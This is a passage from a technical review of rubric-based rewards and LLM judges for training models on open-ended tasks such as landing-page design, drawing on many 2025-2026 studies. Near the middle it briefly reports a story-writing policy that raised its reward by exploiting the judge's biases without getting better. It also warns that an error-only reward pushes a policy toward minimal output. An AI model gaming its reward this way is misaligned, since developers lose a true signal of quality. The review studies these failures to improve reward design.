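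*QUBRIC* addresses half of this objection by treating content that both responses share as probably essential. This is sensible for facts in an answer but riskier for pages, because two models may both use a row of three cards by default.

Liu and Wang's alternative, ReVeR, goes back to the prompt but asks more of the rubric writer. The model first reasons about what the user wants, what a competent reader would expect, and how a response could look relevant but fail. It then writes hard rules, which are pass or fail, and principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The instructions tell it to keep a criterion only if the criterion:

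- follows from the instruction or the type of task
- can be met by good responses that differ substantially
- stays useful for responses nobody has seen yet
- captures a condition of success or failure
- doesn't repeat another criterion.

The second test is especially useful for design. "The headline is easy to read" passes it, and "the headline is white on navy" does not.

Liu and Wang compared the resulting rubrics with ones that experts had written from the instructions alone. Even the best generated rubrics differed a great deal from the experts'. The comparison used F1, which combines the share of generated criteria that match an expert's with the share of the experts' criteria that the generated rubric covers. On instruction-following tasks, ReVeR scored 46.3%, against 34.9% for the better of two generators trained on contrasts. On chat, the figures were 32.1% and 23.6%.

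Those generators differ from ReVeR in other ways, so a second experiment is more informative. Liu and Wang trained ReVeR's own rubric writer further, rewarding it whenever its rubric led the judge to score the preferred response of a pair above the other. Its F1 on instruction following fell from 46.3% to 38.1%. Selecting criteria that separate two responses made the rubrics less specific to the task. They tended to lose explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and gain generic qualities, such as accuracy.

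However, the less faithful rubrics worked about as well in training. With GRPO, the policy trained on them averaged 57.4 on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 56.6 for the policy trained on the more faithful ones. With another method, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, the more faithful rubrics led to the higher average, 57.9 compared with 57.4. Liu and Wang conclude that a rubric's agreement with experts and its usefulness in training need separate tests. Their experiments didn't include visual design, where the difference could be larger or smaller.

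### Criteria merged from several models

Li, Zhao and colleagues accept the risk that Liu and Wang describe and try to reduce it by combining sources. Their dataset, RubricHub, has rubrics for about 110,000 questions, produced in three stages:

1. A model writes criteria from the question and a reference response, following set principles such as testing one thing per criterion.
2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, do this separately. Another step merges their lists, combining two items only if they mean exactly the same thing.
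3. A model studies two of the best responses and adds stricter criteria that could tell an excellent response from an exceptional one.

The second stage addresses what Li, Zhao and colleagues call perspective bias, the tendency of a single model to reject good responses that present things differently from how it would. To measure what each stage adds, they trained the same 14-billion-parameter model with progressively fuller rubrics and tested it on two medical benchmarks:

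| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, without the principles or a reference | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With principles and a reference response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With lists merged from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With stricter criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Merging helped, but its gain was the smallest or second-smallest on each benchmark. It can correct a preference that only one model has. If every model prefers large rounded cards, the merged list will still include that preference.

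The full pipeline made a bigger difference when Li, Zhao and colleagues used it to rewrite the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions. Training on the same questions with the new rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. Reinforcement learning helped much less in creative writing, which is closer to design. It added 3.5 points to a model already fine-tuned on high-scoring examples (66.9 to 70.4), compared with almost 25 on HealthBench. The scales differ, though, and HealthBench is itself graded by rubric.

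The pipeline has two problems when applied to design. First, it starts from a reference response, which the landing page lacks. *AesCode* uses a generated picture instead, but this ties some of its checks to one layout. Second, the third stage chooses its two "best" responses partly by their scores on the earlier rubrics. If those rubrics reward a certain look, the stricter criteria will probably refine that look instead of testing whether it is good.

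### Counting errors instead

Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, propose giving up on a description of the ideal output and counting errors. They argue that this suits any task that meets three conditions:

- Many different outputs are acceptable, so no single one defines "good".
- An output is good if it follows the request and has no observable errors.
- The errors fall into recognizable categories, and a judge can find them by inspection.

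They say that open-ended design meets these conditions, but their experiments are on virtual try-on, where a model receives a photo of a person and a photo of a garment and produces a picture of the person wearing it. The fabric can fall in many acceptable ways, but the sleeves must be the right length.

Ikezogwo and colleagues trained the same image model with GRPO under four different rewards, using GPT-5-mini as the judge each time:

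- **Direct scoring:** the judge gives the image one score from 0 to 1.
- **Rubric:** a model writes 18 to 30 weighted criteria for each pair of photos, and the judge marks each one pass or fail.
- **Explicit error counting:** the judge lists every error and its severity, and a formula turns the list into a score.
- **Implicit error counting:** the judge counts errors without reporting the count and scores five aspects from 0 to 1. The reward is their average.

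The five aspects are the garment's fit and placement, its color and pattern, realism, lighting, and whether the person and background stay the same. The judge also writes a short summary of the errors, but the summary doesn't affect the reward.

Some pairs of photos are harder than others, so Ikezogwo and colleagues rescale the scores within each group:

**calibrated reward = 0.05 + 0.95 × σ((reward − median) / (1.4826 × MAD))**

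MAD is the median distance of the group's scores from their median, and the constant 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The logistic function σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and the order of the images stays the same.

Explicit lists were too unstable in practice, although a developer can read them and check the arithmetic. In one training group of eight images of a dress with long sheer sleeves, the judge's error counts ranged from 0 to 17. An image that had lost the sleeves altogether got a perfect 1.0 because the judge found no errors in it. An image with the correct sleeves got 0.874 because the judge counted a flattened skirt and a visible seam as errors. Calibration can't fix this because it would keep the two images in the same wrong order.

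The same thing happened across many groups. At step 40 of training, the explicit judge reported no errors in 24.5% of images and as many as 26 in others. The implicit judge's error summaries had a median of 5 errors and a maximum of 10, and none was empty.

For the final comparison, Ikezogwo and colleagues used a more careful error count. GPT-5 looks at several images for the same pair of photos, pools the errors it finds, and checks every image again against the pool. A missing sleeve that it notices in one image thus prompts it to check the sleeves in the others. A major error counts 5 and a minor one 1, so lower totals are better. The garment photo is either flat (a product shot of the garment laid out) or non-flat (someone else is wearing it):

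| Reward used in training | Errors, flat | Errors, non-flat |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Explicit error counting | 6.03 | 5.72 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| Direct scoring | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Implicit error counting | 5.31 | 5.20 |

### Does error counting beat rubrics?

Implicit error counting came first in both columns, but the differences are small. Its lead over the rubric is about 0.3, or less than a third of one minor error per image. On non-flat photos, the model trained with the rubric made slightly more errors than the starting model.

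The main measure is also an error count, which favors a model trained to reduce errors. Ikezogwo and colleagues report two results that partly address this. The model trained on implicit counting also scored higher than the rubric-trained model when GPT-5 graded both by rubric (0.88 against 0.83 on flat photos). When Qwen3.6, an open model from another company, repeated the error count on non-flat photos, the order was the same and the gap was wider, at 5.38 for implicit counting, 5.55 for direct scoring and 5.91 for the rubric.

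The results are less clear on measures that need no judge. Two older datasets include real photos of the person in the garment, so a program can measure how far each generated image is from the real one (lower is better). On one dataset, implicit counting did best, with 0.047 against 0.049 for direct scoring and 0.055 for the rubric. On the other, it did worst, with 0.035 against 0.029 for direct scoring and 0.031 for the rubric.

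Direct scoring casts more serious doubt on the claim that counting errors caused the improvement. It also beat the rubric in both columns of the table, without any instruction to count. On non-flat photos, it scored 5.28, almost the same as the 5.26 for implicit counting without the calibration step. The two prompts are also nearly identical. Ikezogwo and colleagues attribute the advantage of implicit counting partly to its five aspect scores, but their direct-scoring prompt requires the same five before the overall score. And because the implicit judge's output doesn't include a count, nobody can tell whether it counted.

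The rubric was a weak baseline. Ikezogwo and colleagues blame its failure on generic criteria, which they say are inevitable without an ideal answer. But their prompt required 8 to 12 generic items on faults such as blur and duplicated limbs. In the group with the sheer sleeves, 19 of the 37 items were such checks, and every image passed them.

They argue that these easy items dilute the reward. Under GRPO, though, an item that every image passes has no effect on training. The problem was more likely that too few of the other items captured what distinguished the images. At step 40 the judge was failing only 3% of items, which left little signal for training. A rubric written under ReVeR's five tests, or with RubricHub's stricter criteria, might have done better.

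The human study supports the error count as a way of choosing images. Annotators ranked eight images for each of 25 pairs of photos, and the pooled error count picked their favorite 60% of the time. Direct scoring and the rubric each picked it 30% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Because 30% of 25 isn't a whole number, the figures must be rounded or averaged. With so few cases, the 60% has a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way. All the images came from the starting model, so the study doesn't show that people prefer the results of training on error counts. Ikezogwo and colleagues leave that question to future work.

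Li, Zhao and colleagues found evidence against the idea that judges assess faults better than merits. Adding penalty criteria to their medical rubrics lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to the judge's low accuracy on those criteria.

### Listing the errors on a page

Some interface errors are at least as easy to list as errors in clothing. Overlapping text, poor contrast, buttons that don't work and content that runs off a phone screen are wrong on almost any page. Fixed checks can find many of these errors, so an explicit list of them can be stable.

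Beyond that, the comparison with clothing gets weaker. Virtual try-on has no ideal output, but the judge can compare the sleeves with the garment photo and the face with the original portrait. A request for a landing page gives the judge almost nothing to compare the page with. A layout too crowded for a landing page may be right for a stock trader's dashboard. Off-center text can be a mistake or a deliberate choice. Weak hierarchy, meaning that nothing shows the visitor where to look first, is a fault of the whole page rather than of any one spot.

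The second condition, that a good output is one without errors, fits design worst. A white page with a headline, one sentence and a working sign-up button could have no errors, and a client might still reject it as dull. Each photograph, chart or animation the policy adds could introduce an error, so a reward based only on errors encourages it to add as little as possible. In try-on, the garment photo prevents this, because leaving out the sleeves counts as an error. A page needs criteria for what it should contain, and the problem of where to get them remains.

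Error counting probably also becomes less useful as models improve. Most countable errors concern craft and functionality, the two criteria on which Claude already did well in Anthropic's system. A page can fall short on the other two, design quality and originality, without containing any errors a judge could count.

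## How finely should a rubric divide quality?

Wherever the criteria come from, their writer has to decide how much each one covers. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, take three levels of detail from educational testing and apply them to rubrics for language models:

- **Holistic:** the judge gives the whole output one overall verdict.
- **Analytic:** the judge scores several dimensions of quality separately.
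- **Atomic:** the judge answers yes/no questions, each about one small thing.

Visual hierarchy, the quality that shows a visitor where to look first, can appear at all three levels. For the accounting app's landing page, the questions might be:

| Level | Question for the judge |
|---|---|
| Holistic | How good is this page, from 1 to 10, considering hierarchy, color, spacing and wording? |
| Analytic | How clear is the visual hierarchy, from 1 (nothing stands out) through 3 (the headline stands out, but other elements compete with it) to 5 (the eye goes to the headline, then the explanation, then the sign-up button)? |
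| Atomic | Is the headline the largest text on the first screen? Is the sign-up button the only element in its color? Does the explanation sit directly below the headline? Is the fine print smaller than the explanation? |

A page with a weak hierarchy can still get a good holistic score if its colors are attractive. The analytic score reveals the weakness, but two judges may disagree about whether the page deserves a 3 or a 4. The atomic questions leave little room for disagreement, and a program could answer most of them. But a page can pass all four and still have a weak hierarchy if something they don't cover, such as a bright cartoon beside the headline, draws the eye first.

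Shan and Shao describe a similar trade-off between formats. Yes/no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a number. Scales with a description for each level fall in between.

Splitting a quality also changes its weight. If hierarchy becomes four items, contrast stays one item, and all items count equally, then hierarchy counts four times as much as contrast. A developer who doesn't want that has to give each hierarchy item a quarter of the contrast item's weight.

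### Do more items make the score more accurate?

The statistical case for many small items is that their errors partly cancel out. Suppose a page deserves to pass all 20 items on a list, and the judge wrongly fails each item 10% of the time. On average the page loses two items, or 0.1 of its score. Equally good pages lose the same amount on average, so GRPO removes that loss when it subtracts the group mean. The random variation around the average remains, and its standard deviation is:

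**error = √(e(1 − e) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)**

Here e is the judge's error rate, n is the number of items, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two items. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the result is √(0.09 / 20), or about 0.07. If ρ is 0.5, the result is √(0.09 × 10.5 / 20), or about 0.22.

| Number of items | Error if independent | Error if correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
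| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Each of the 20 items is worth 0.05, so the independent errors amount to a little more than one item, and the correlated errors amount to more than four. With a correlation of 0.5, adding more items cannot bring the error below about 0.21.

In this example, a correlation of 0.5 means that a judge that has wrongly failed one item has a 55% chance of wrongly failing each of the others. That could happen if one impression influences all the answers, which psychologists call the halo effect. For example, a judge that finds the page dated may also call the headline small, the button dull and the spacing uneven.

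AesCode's judge answers about 14 questions in a single call, so an early impression may affect later answers. Asking each question in a separate call would prevent this but take about 14 times as many calls. It wouldn't remove a bias that affects every answer, such as a preference for dark pages.

### When every page gets the same score

A rubric can give the policy no training signal even when the judge makes no mistakes. If eight pages in a group each pass 19 of 20 equally weighted items, every reward equals the group mean of 0.95, so every advantage is zero. This happens even if one page hides the sign-up button and another has uneven spacing in its footer. Giving those two items different weights would separate these pages, but it wouldn't separate an outstanding page from a plain one if both pass every item.

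If the judge then wrongly fails one more item on one page, that page's reward drops to 0.90 and standard GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65, as in the earlier example of a single mistake among eight pages. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, the page's advantage would be only −0.044. The mistake does less harm, but a real difference of the same size would also have little effect on the policy.

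Motwani and colleagues trained a small model to write short stories, which were scored against a fixed rubric. The reward climbed steadily to near its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve. They attribute this partly to the model exploiting the judge's biases and partly to the use of absolute scores.

One remedy is to compare the stories in a group with one another. For each criterion, a story's reward is the share of the other stories that it beats. These rewards average one half however good the group is, so they can't all reach the maximum. But the judge has to pick a winner even when two stories are equally good, and that choice may be random.

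Another remedy is to use harder criteria. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) instruct their rubric writer to favor criteria that still separate responses when all of them are broadly acceptable. For the landing page, "the headline says what the app does for a small business" would stay useful longer than "there is a headline."

### The case for asking about one criterion at a time

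Motwani and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for dividing quality, in an analysis they call informal. It concerns a judge that compares two outputs, and it measures how much a single verdict reveals about one criterion. Applied to the hierarchy of two landing pages, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let Δ be the true difference in hierarchy between the first page and the second.
2. If the question covers only hierarchy, the judge prefers the first page with probability σ(βΔ). The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and β is the judge's sensitivity to differences. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons.
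3. If the question covers the whole page, hierarchy has only a share α of the total weight. The other criteria contribute a combined difference Z, so the probability becomes σ(β(αΔ + Z)).
4. Fisher information, a standard statistical measure, gives the amount that one verdict reveals about Δ. It is β²p(1 − p) for the hierarchy question and α²β²p(1 − p) for the overall question, where p is the probability from the matching step above.
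5. When both comparisons are close calls, with p near one half, the second quantity is α² times the first. With K equally weighted criteria, that is 1/K².

With 20 criteria, asking which of two closely matched pages is better overall gives about 1/400 as much information about hierarchy as asking which has the better hierarchy. If the probabilities are less even but stay between 10% and 90%, the ratio is still within a factor of 2.8 of 1/400.

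Suppose the first page's hierarchy is better by 2, the pages are otherwise equal, and β is 1. A judge comparing only hierarchy prefers the first page 88% of the time. A judge comparing the pages overall prefers it 52.5% of the time, because averaging over 20 criteria shrinks the difference from 2 to 0.1. If the second page is better by 0.2 on each of the other 19 criteria, the first page wins only 48% of overall comparisons, so the reward slightly favors the page with the worse hierarchy.

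The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The overall verdict is a weighted sum.** Each criterion contributes separately, so the model has no place for a headline that works only because of the empty space around it.
- **The judge is equally sensitive in both comparisons.** In practice a judge may find it easier to tell which page is better than to tell which has the better hierarchy. With 20 equal criteria, though, it would have to be 20 times as sensitive to make up the difference.
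- **The other criteria's contribution is fixed.** Motwani and colleagues point out that this flatters the overall judge. In training, a single verdict doesn't reveal whether hierarchy or something else decided it.
- **A judge comparing one criterion ignores the others.** The halo effect breaks this assumption. If one impression settles all 20 answers, the developer has paid for the same answer 20 times.

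The figure of 1/400 also compares one overall verdict with one verdict on a single criterion. Grading all 20 criteria separately takes 20 calls, and with the same number of calls, 20 overall verdicts would carry 1/20 as much information about each criterion as the separate verdicts do.

In this model, an overall verdict gives a diluted measure of hierarchy, but it measures the weighted sum of all the criteria without dilution. If the developer wants to improve that sum, the case for separate questions is weaker than the 1/400 figure implies. That case is strongest when the judge's implicit weights are wrong, or when the developer wants to improve one quality in particular.

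### Does a finer rubric judge better?

Several experiments have tested this on finished outputs, without training a policy. One of them, *WebVR* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2026), uses a benchmark in which models recreate 175 web pages from screen recordings. Each page has its own list of 32 to 248 yes/no items. Under a rule called "extreme atomicity", each item covers exactly one visible property, such as whether an element exists, where it sits or what it looks like.

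For 50 of the pages, five experts in interface design compared recreations and chose the one closer to the recording. Dai and colleagues then checked how often three judge models agreed with the experts' consensus. The figures are averages over the three models:

| What the judges examined | Agreement without a rubric | Agreement with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Video of the page | 66.7% | 79.3% |
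| Code and video | 64.0% | 86.7% |

The best judge, Kimi-K2.5, agreed with the experts on 48 of the 50 pages when it had the rubric, the code and the video, and on 38 without the rubric. The judges also gave higher scores, closer together, when they had no rubric, which would make those scores a poor reward.

These gains are large, but they are relative to using no rubric at all, so five analytic scores might have helped as much as 100 atomic items. The judges and experts also had the recording to compare against, and a request for a landing page comes with no such reference.

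Dai and colleagues also ran their judge three times and found that its overall score varied by only about half a point out of 100. This suggests that random errors have little effect on the overall score, since they largely average out over so many items and pages. Repeating the runs would not reveal a consistent bias, though, because the judge would give the same wrong answers each time.

Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, compared a coarse rubric with a somewhat finer one. One version of their judge gave each page a single score from 1 to 10. The other gave four such scores, for how well the screenshot met the request, how good it looked, how well the code met the request, and how good the code was. The overall score was the average of the four. They tested both versions on 200 tasks from WebDev Arena, where people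 vote between two models' answers to the same web development request:

| Outcome | One score | Four scores |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score for the page people preferred | 48.5% | 69.5% |
| Equal scores | 28.5% | 8.5% |
| Higher score for the other page | 23.0% | 22.0% |

Sansford and colleagues report this gain of 21 percentage points as 43.3% higher agreement, a relative figure. Part of the gain comes from having fewer ties. An average of four scores can take 37 values and a single score only 10, so ties become less likely even if the judge has not improved. Breaking the same number of ties by flipping a coin would have added 10 points.

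Finer criteria may explain the other 11 points, but so may another difference between the two versions. The single-score judge assessed the code and screenshot together, while the four-score version assessed them separately.

Fewer ties are useful for training if the extra verdicts are mostly right, as they seem to have been here. Over the 200 tasks, the four-score judge produced 40 fewer ties, 42 more correct verdicts and two fewer wrong ones.

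Adding steps to a single scale is different from adding criteria, and it may not help. Sansford and colleagues cite earlier work in which a finer scale for one overall score added noise and reduced agreement with people. Their own experiment doesn't include yes/no items, but the WebDevJudge benchmark compares them with graded scales.

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested more levels, using health questions from HealthBench. Judges of several sizes from the Qwen family scored a good and a bad answer to each question under four conditions:

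- no rubric
- five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness
- 37 narrower criteria shared by many questions
- criteria that physicians had written for that particular question.

The judges picked the good answer most often when they used the question-specific criteria. They also did better with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric. Coarse criteria often produced ties because the judges found that both answers satisfied them. An answer can be generally complete and well expressed but omit a warning that a particular patient needs.

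The test may have favored the question-specific criteria. Physicians wrote the good answers, but Dhole and Agichtein produced the bad ones by having a model answer each question while following criteria written for other questions. Such answers are likely to fail to address the question, and a question-specific rubric detects that flaw best. The criteria also became more specific as they became more closely tied to the question, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. For example, "the page states the monthly price" is both more specific than "the page is complete" and more closely tied to a particular task.

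However, breaking answers into small parts evidently doesn't guarantee better verdicts, even for text. OpenTrain AI, a site that summarizes research papers, describes an experiment on question answering with four families of models. A holistic judge, which graded each answer as a whole, was more accurate than an atomic one on two of three benchmarks, and the atomic judge had a small advantage on the third.

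### Does a finer rubric train better?

Weng and colleagues tested the same rewards in both ways, first by ranking finished answers and then by training a policy. Their rubric has several weighted criteria written for each prompt, and the judge marks each one yes, partly or no. The alternative is one overall score from 0 to 10, given without the rubric. They ranked answers on RewardBench v2, a general test of reward models, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model that they then tested on WritingBench, among other benchmarks:

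| Reward | Ranking answers | Writing score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | not applicable | 50.4 |
| One overall score | 80.0 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 77.0 | 57.9 |
| Both | 84.7 | 58.4 |

The overall score ranked answers more accurately, but training with the rubric produced a model that wrote better, so ranking accuracy would have been the wrong basis for choosing a reward for this task. One possible reason is that the answers in a training group all come from the same policy, so they may be too similar for an overall score to separate. Weng and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The two rewards did equally well on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions (64.6 and 64.7).

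Combining the two improved ranking a lot but added only half a point to the writing score, about as much as the score varied between repeated tests. Weng and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the criteria, so their study only compares having several criteria with having none.

Motwani and colleagues trained with criteria that arrived one at a time. They began with a single criterion for short stories, whether the story follows the prompt, and added another every 100 steps until there were 13. The newest criterion always had half the total weight, and the older ones shared the rest. A frozen copy of the starting model served as the judge. They also tried the schedule and the pairwise comparisons separately, and repeated most of the tests on HealthBench:

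| Reward | Stories: win rate against the starting model | Health: improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Whole rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | not reported |
| Criteria added gradually, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Criteria added gradually, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

For stories, most of the gain came from the comparisons, and adding criteria gradually didn't help without them. For health answers, most of the gain came from adding criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of criterion. A judge can check whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment without seeing another answer, but whether a story has a clear plot is more subjective and easier to decide by comparison. A landing page needs both kinds of criteria, since a judge can check text contrast on a single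 page, while visual hierarchy is easier to judge by comparing pages.

Three professional annotators preferred the fully trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, so the gain isn't limited to a judge's scores. But because the experiment changed the timing and weights of the criteria as well as their number, it doesn't directly test the 1/K² result. The method also requires many verdicts, since comparing every pair among eight stories on 13 criteria takes 364 per prompt.

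Another of their experiments shows a danger in rewarding only one narrow quality. They trained each model for 200 steps on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. A model trained only on visual hierarchy might likewise produce pages with an enormous headline and little else.

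The closest training evidence for design comes from AesCode, where yes/no questions helped much more as rewards than one overall grade. But small criteria don't always need separate verdicts. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments, a single rating based on the whole list of criteria worked better overall.

### How small is too small?

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) argue that following the rule of one property per item literally degrades the reward. They argue that each criterion should instead cover the smallest unit that still means something, which they call "maximum viable atomicity". They work at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, and their experts write 10 to 40 criteria per prompt.

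A rubric that divides an answer too finely can reward a wrong one. For a sodium bicarbonate question in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the right answer was about 150 milliequivalents over four hours. A rubric could split this into three items: the dose is about 150, the unit is milliequivalents, and the answer covers the first four hours. An answer that recommends 780 milliequivalents over four hours would then get two-thirds of the credit for a dose about five times too large. Mehta and colleagues warn about this kind of partial credit, which can train a policy to give confident wrong answers that resemble the right one.

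They report no experiment comparing literal atomicity with their version. They did train a 4-billion-parameter model with their rubrics on about 900 prompts, which raised the share of criteria it met on new prompts from 57.9% to 73.4%. Its scores on two outside tests of instruction following also rose, by 8.4 and 10.1 points. These gains show that the rubrics work as rewards for text, but not that the size of the criteria is the reason.

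Weng and colleagues give a related reason for keeping some judgments broad. Criteria scored independently can miss how the parts of a response interact, especially when the responses are already good. Most of what a designer would call hierarchy is interaction, since an element stands out only in relation to its surroundings. This suggests writing criteria about how elements work together instead of whether they are present:

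| Presence | Working together |
|---|---|
| The page has a headline, an explanation and a button | The headline, explanation and button lead a new visitor from what the app does to signing up |
| The page has a price table | The price table makes the difference between the plans easy to see |
| The page has empty space | Empty space separates the sign-up form from the customer quotes |

A policy can also pass a presence criterion cheaply, by adding the element whether or not it improves the page.

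AesCode gives some support for the criteria on the right, since its questions worked better when tied to a graph of how the page's elements relate. But the graph also records each element's own properties, so the relations may not explain all of the improvement.

A judge is more likely to make mistakes on broader criteria. Finding a price table is easier than deciding whether it makes the plans easy to compare. Mehta and colleagues therefore test each criterion before using it. The criterion's writer grades a sample response by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the response to reverse the correct verdict and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. A criterion that a poem should avoid alliteration failed this test because the judge objected to the phrase "his heart", so the writer revised it to define alliteration more precisely.

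The same test can reveal criteria that are too narrow. A designer could add the bright cartoon beside the headline of a landing page with a clear hierarchy, then run the rubric again. If all four atomic questions still get a yes, the rubric needs a broader one, such as whether anything competes with the headline for attention.

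## Does the judge read a page correctly and consistently?

A good criterion still needs a judge that applies it correctly. Suppose a judge has to decide whether the sign-up button on the accounting app's page stands out. Three things can go wrong:

- The judge contradicts itself, passing the button on one run and failing it on the next.
- Two judges contradict each other, so the reward depends on which one the developer happened to choose.
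- All the judges agree but are wrong, and pass a button that no visitor would notice.

Running the judge again on the same page reveals where it contradicts itself, and adding another model reveals where the two disagree. Errors that every judge makes can be found only by comparing the verdicts with human judgments or with a known fact about the page. These errors are also the most dangerous in training, because they push the policy in the same direction every time.

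### Labels that people can agree on

In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 654 pairs of web pages. They started with 10,501 requests from WebDev Arena, each with two models' pages and a user's vote. They removed duplicates, unsafe or unclear requests, and pages that failed to open, then sampled from the rest.

They also removed requests that called for little interaction. A model scored how much interaction each request called for from 0 to 10, and they kept only those that scored at least 8. In the examples given to the model, a chess game scores 9, a site selling craft chocolate scores 5, and a request for a "unique and incredibly beautiful design" scores 3. The accounting app's landing page would probably have been excluded too. About a third of the remaining pairs count as digital design, but the benchmark tests judges more on working applications than on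 looks.

The users' original votes were poor labels. Two annotators with software backgrounds used both pages in each of 100 pairs and chose the better one or called a tie. They agreed with each other 65% of the time and with the original votes only 53% of the time.

Li and colleagues therefore gave the annotators a rubric tree for each request. Its three branches cover what the user wants, what should be visible, and what should happen when someone uses the page. Each branch divides until it reaches yes/no items. Writing a tree by hand took about 20 minutes, so after a trial on 50 pairs they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the remaining trees, with about 30 items each.

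| Who agreed | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators and original voters, no rubric (100 pairs) | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Annotators with each other, no rubric (100 pairs) | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Annotators with each other, human-written rubric (50 pairs) | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Annotators with each other, model-written rubric (50 pairs) | 90.0% | 95.1% |

The rubric raised agreement between annotators from 65% to 92%, mainly by helping them settle when to call a tie. Without a rubric, they could already mostly tell which page was better, and they agreed 91.3% of the time when ties were left out.

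The labels also reflect the annotators' instructions, which put working features ahead of looks unless the request focused on design. Two people who follow the same rules will agree more often, but visitors to the page may not agree with them.

### How well the judges matched the labels

Each judge received the request and the code, and those that can read images also received a screenshot of each page as it first loaded. The judge rated every page from 1 to 5 on 13 criteria. If the totals differed by more than one point, the higher-scoring page won; otherwise the pages tied. Only one criterion is about visual appeal, while three are about code quality, which visitors never see.

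The table gives the agreement of some of the judges with the labels:

| Judge | Scoring one page at a time | Comparing both pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 65.8% |
| People | not tested | 84.6% |

GPT-4.1 did best among the models, but it agreed with the labels about 14 percentage points less often than people did. Correcting for chance widens the gap. The labels mark the first page as better in 269 pairs, the second in 276 and neither in 109. If a judge gives each verdict as often as it appears in the labels, the two will agree 37.5% of the time by chance. On that assumption, kappa is about 0.53 for GPT-4.1 and about 0.75 for people.

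Judges did about 8 points better on average when they compared the pages than when they scored each one separately. Li and colleagues suggest that a comparison draws attention to what differs, while a separate score requires a stable idea of what a 3 or a 4 means. The training systems described earlier use the less accurate method, scoring one page at a time. When scoring pages separately in this test, GPT-4o, the judge in WebGen-R1, matched the labels only 57.7% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the judge in ReLook, matched them only 50.0% of the time. However, the test used different prompts from those systems, and its labels put function first.

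Yes/no items helped only in pointwise scoring. When the yes/no rubric trees replaced the 1-to-5 ratings, agreement with the annotators rose from 60.9% to 65.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 59.9% to 66.3% for DeepSeek-V3. Part of the gain probably arose because the annotators had used the same trees when they wrote the labels. In pairwise comparison, the type of guidance made little difference. With no criteria, GPT-4.1 reached 68.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 70.0%.

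Li and colleagues saw agreement level off near 70% as models got larger, but the best judges in this test date from 2025, so that plateau may not hold for current models.

### Verdicts that change with the order

A judge that compares two pages should choose the same one whichever comes first. In *WebDevJudge*, three judges did so for 83% to 90% of pairs. When GPT-4.1 had no criteria, it chose whichever page came second in 15.8% of pairs and whichever came first in 0.9%. The prompts for rubric and 1-to-5 judging included an instruction to ignore the order, but the order still affected some choices.

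This fault barely shows in the agreement rate. Swapping the order changed a judge's agreement with the labels by at most 1.5 points, because about as many verdicts became right as became wrong.

A common remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the pages swapped, and call a tie if its answer changes. This lowered agreement in five of six tests, by up to 2.7 points. The reason may be that the judge often changes its answer on pairs where one page is better. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that ties were no more common among the inconsistent verdicts than wins or losses.

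Order can matter far more when the judge sees only screenshots. Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptUI*, report results on 300 pairs of interface designs with known winners. The winners come from A/B tests, in which a company shows each version to different visitors and measures what they do. The judge had to choose the design more likely to lead users to the intended action:

| Judge | Right when the winner came first | Right when the winner came second | Right in both orders |
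|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% | 89.8% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 84.6% | 26.4% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 25% |

These figures imply that GPT-5 changed its answer on about 61% of pairs. When it kept the same answer, it was right about 81% of the time. A developer who asked twice and kept only the consistent answers would therefore have fewer verdicts, but they would be much more accurate.

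The judges in *WebDevJudge* were older but more consistent, probably because their pages were easier to compare. The judges could read the code, and the pages came from two different models. Two versions in an A/B test, by contrast, may differ only in a button or a line of text.

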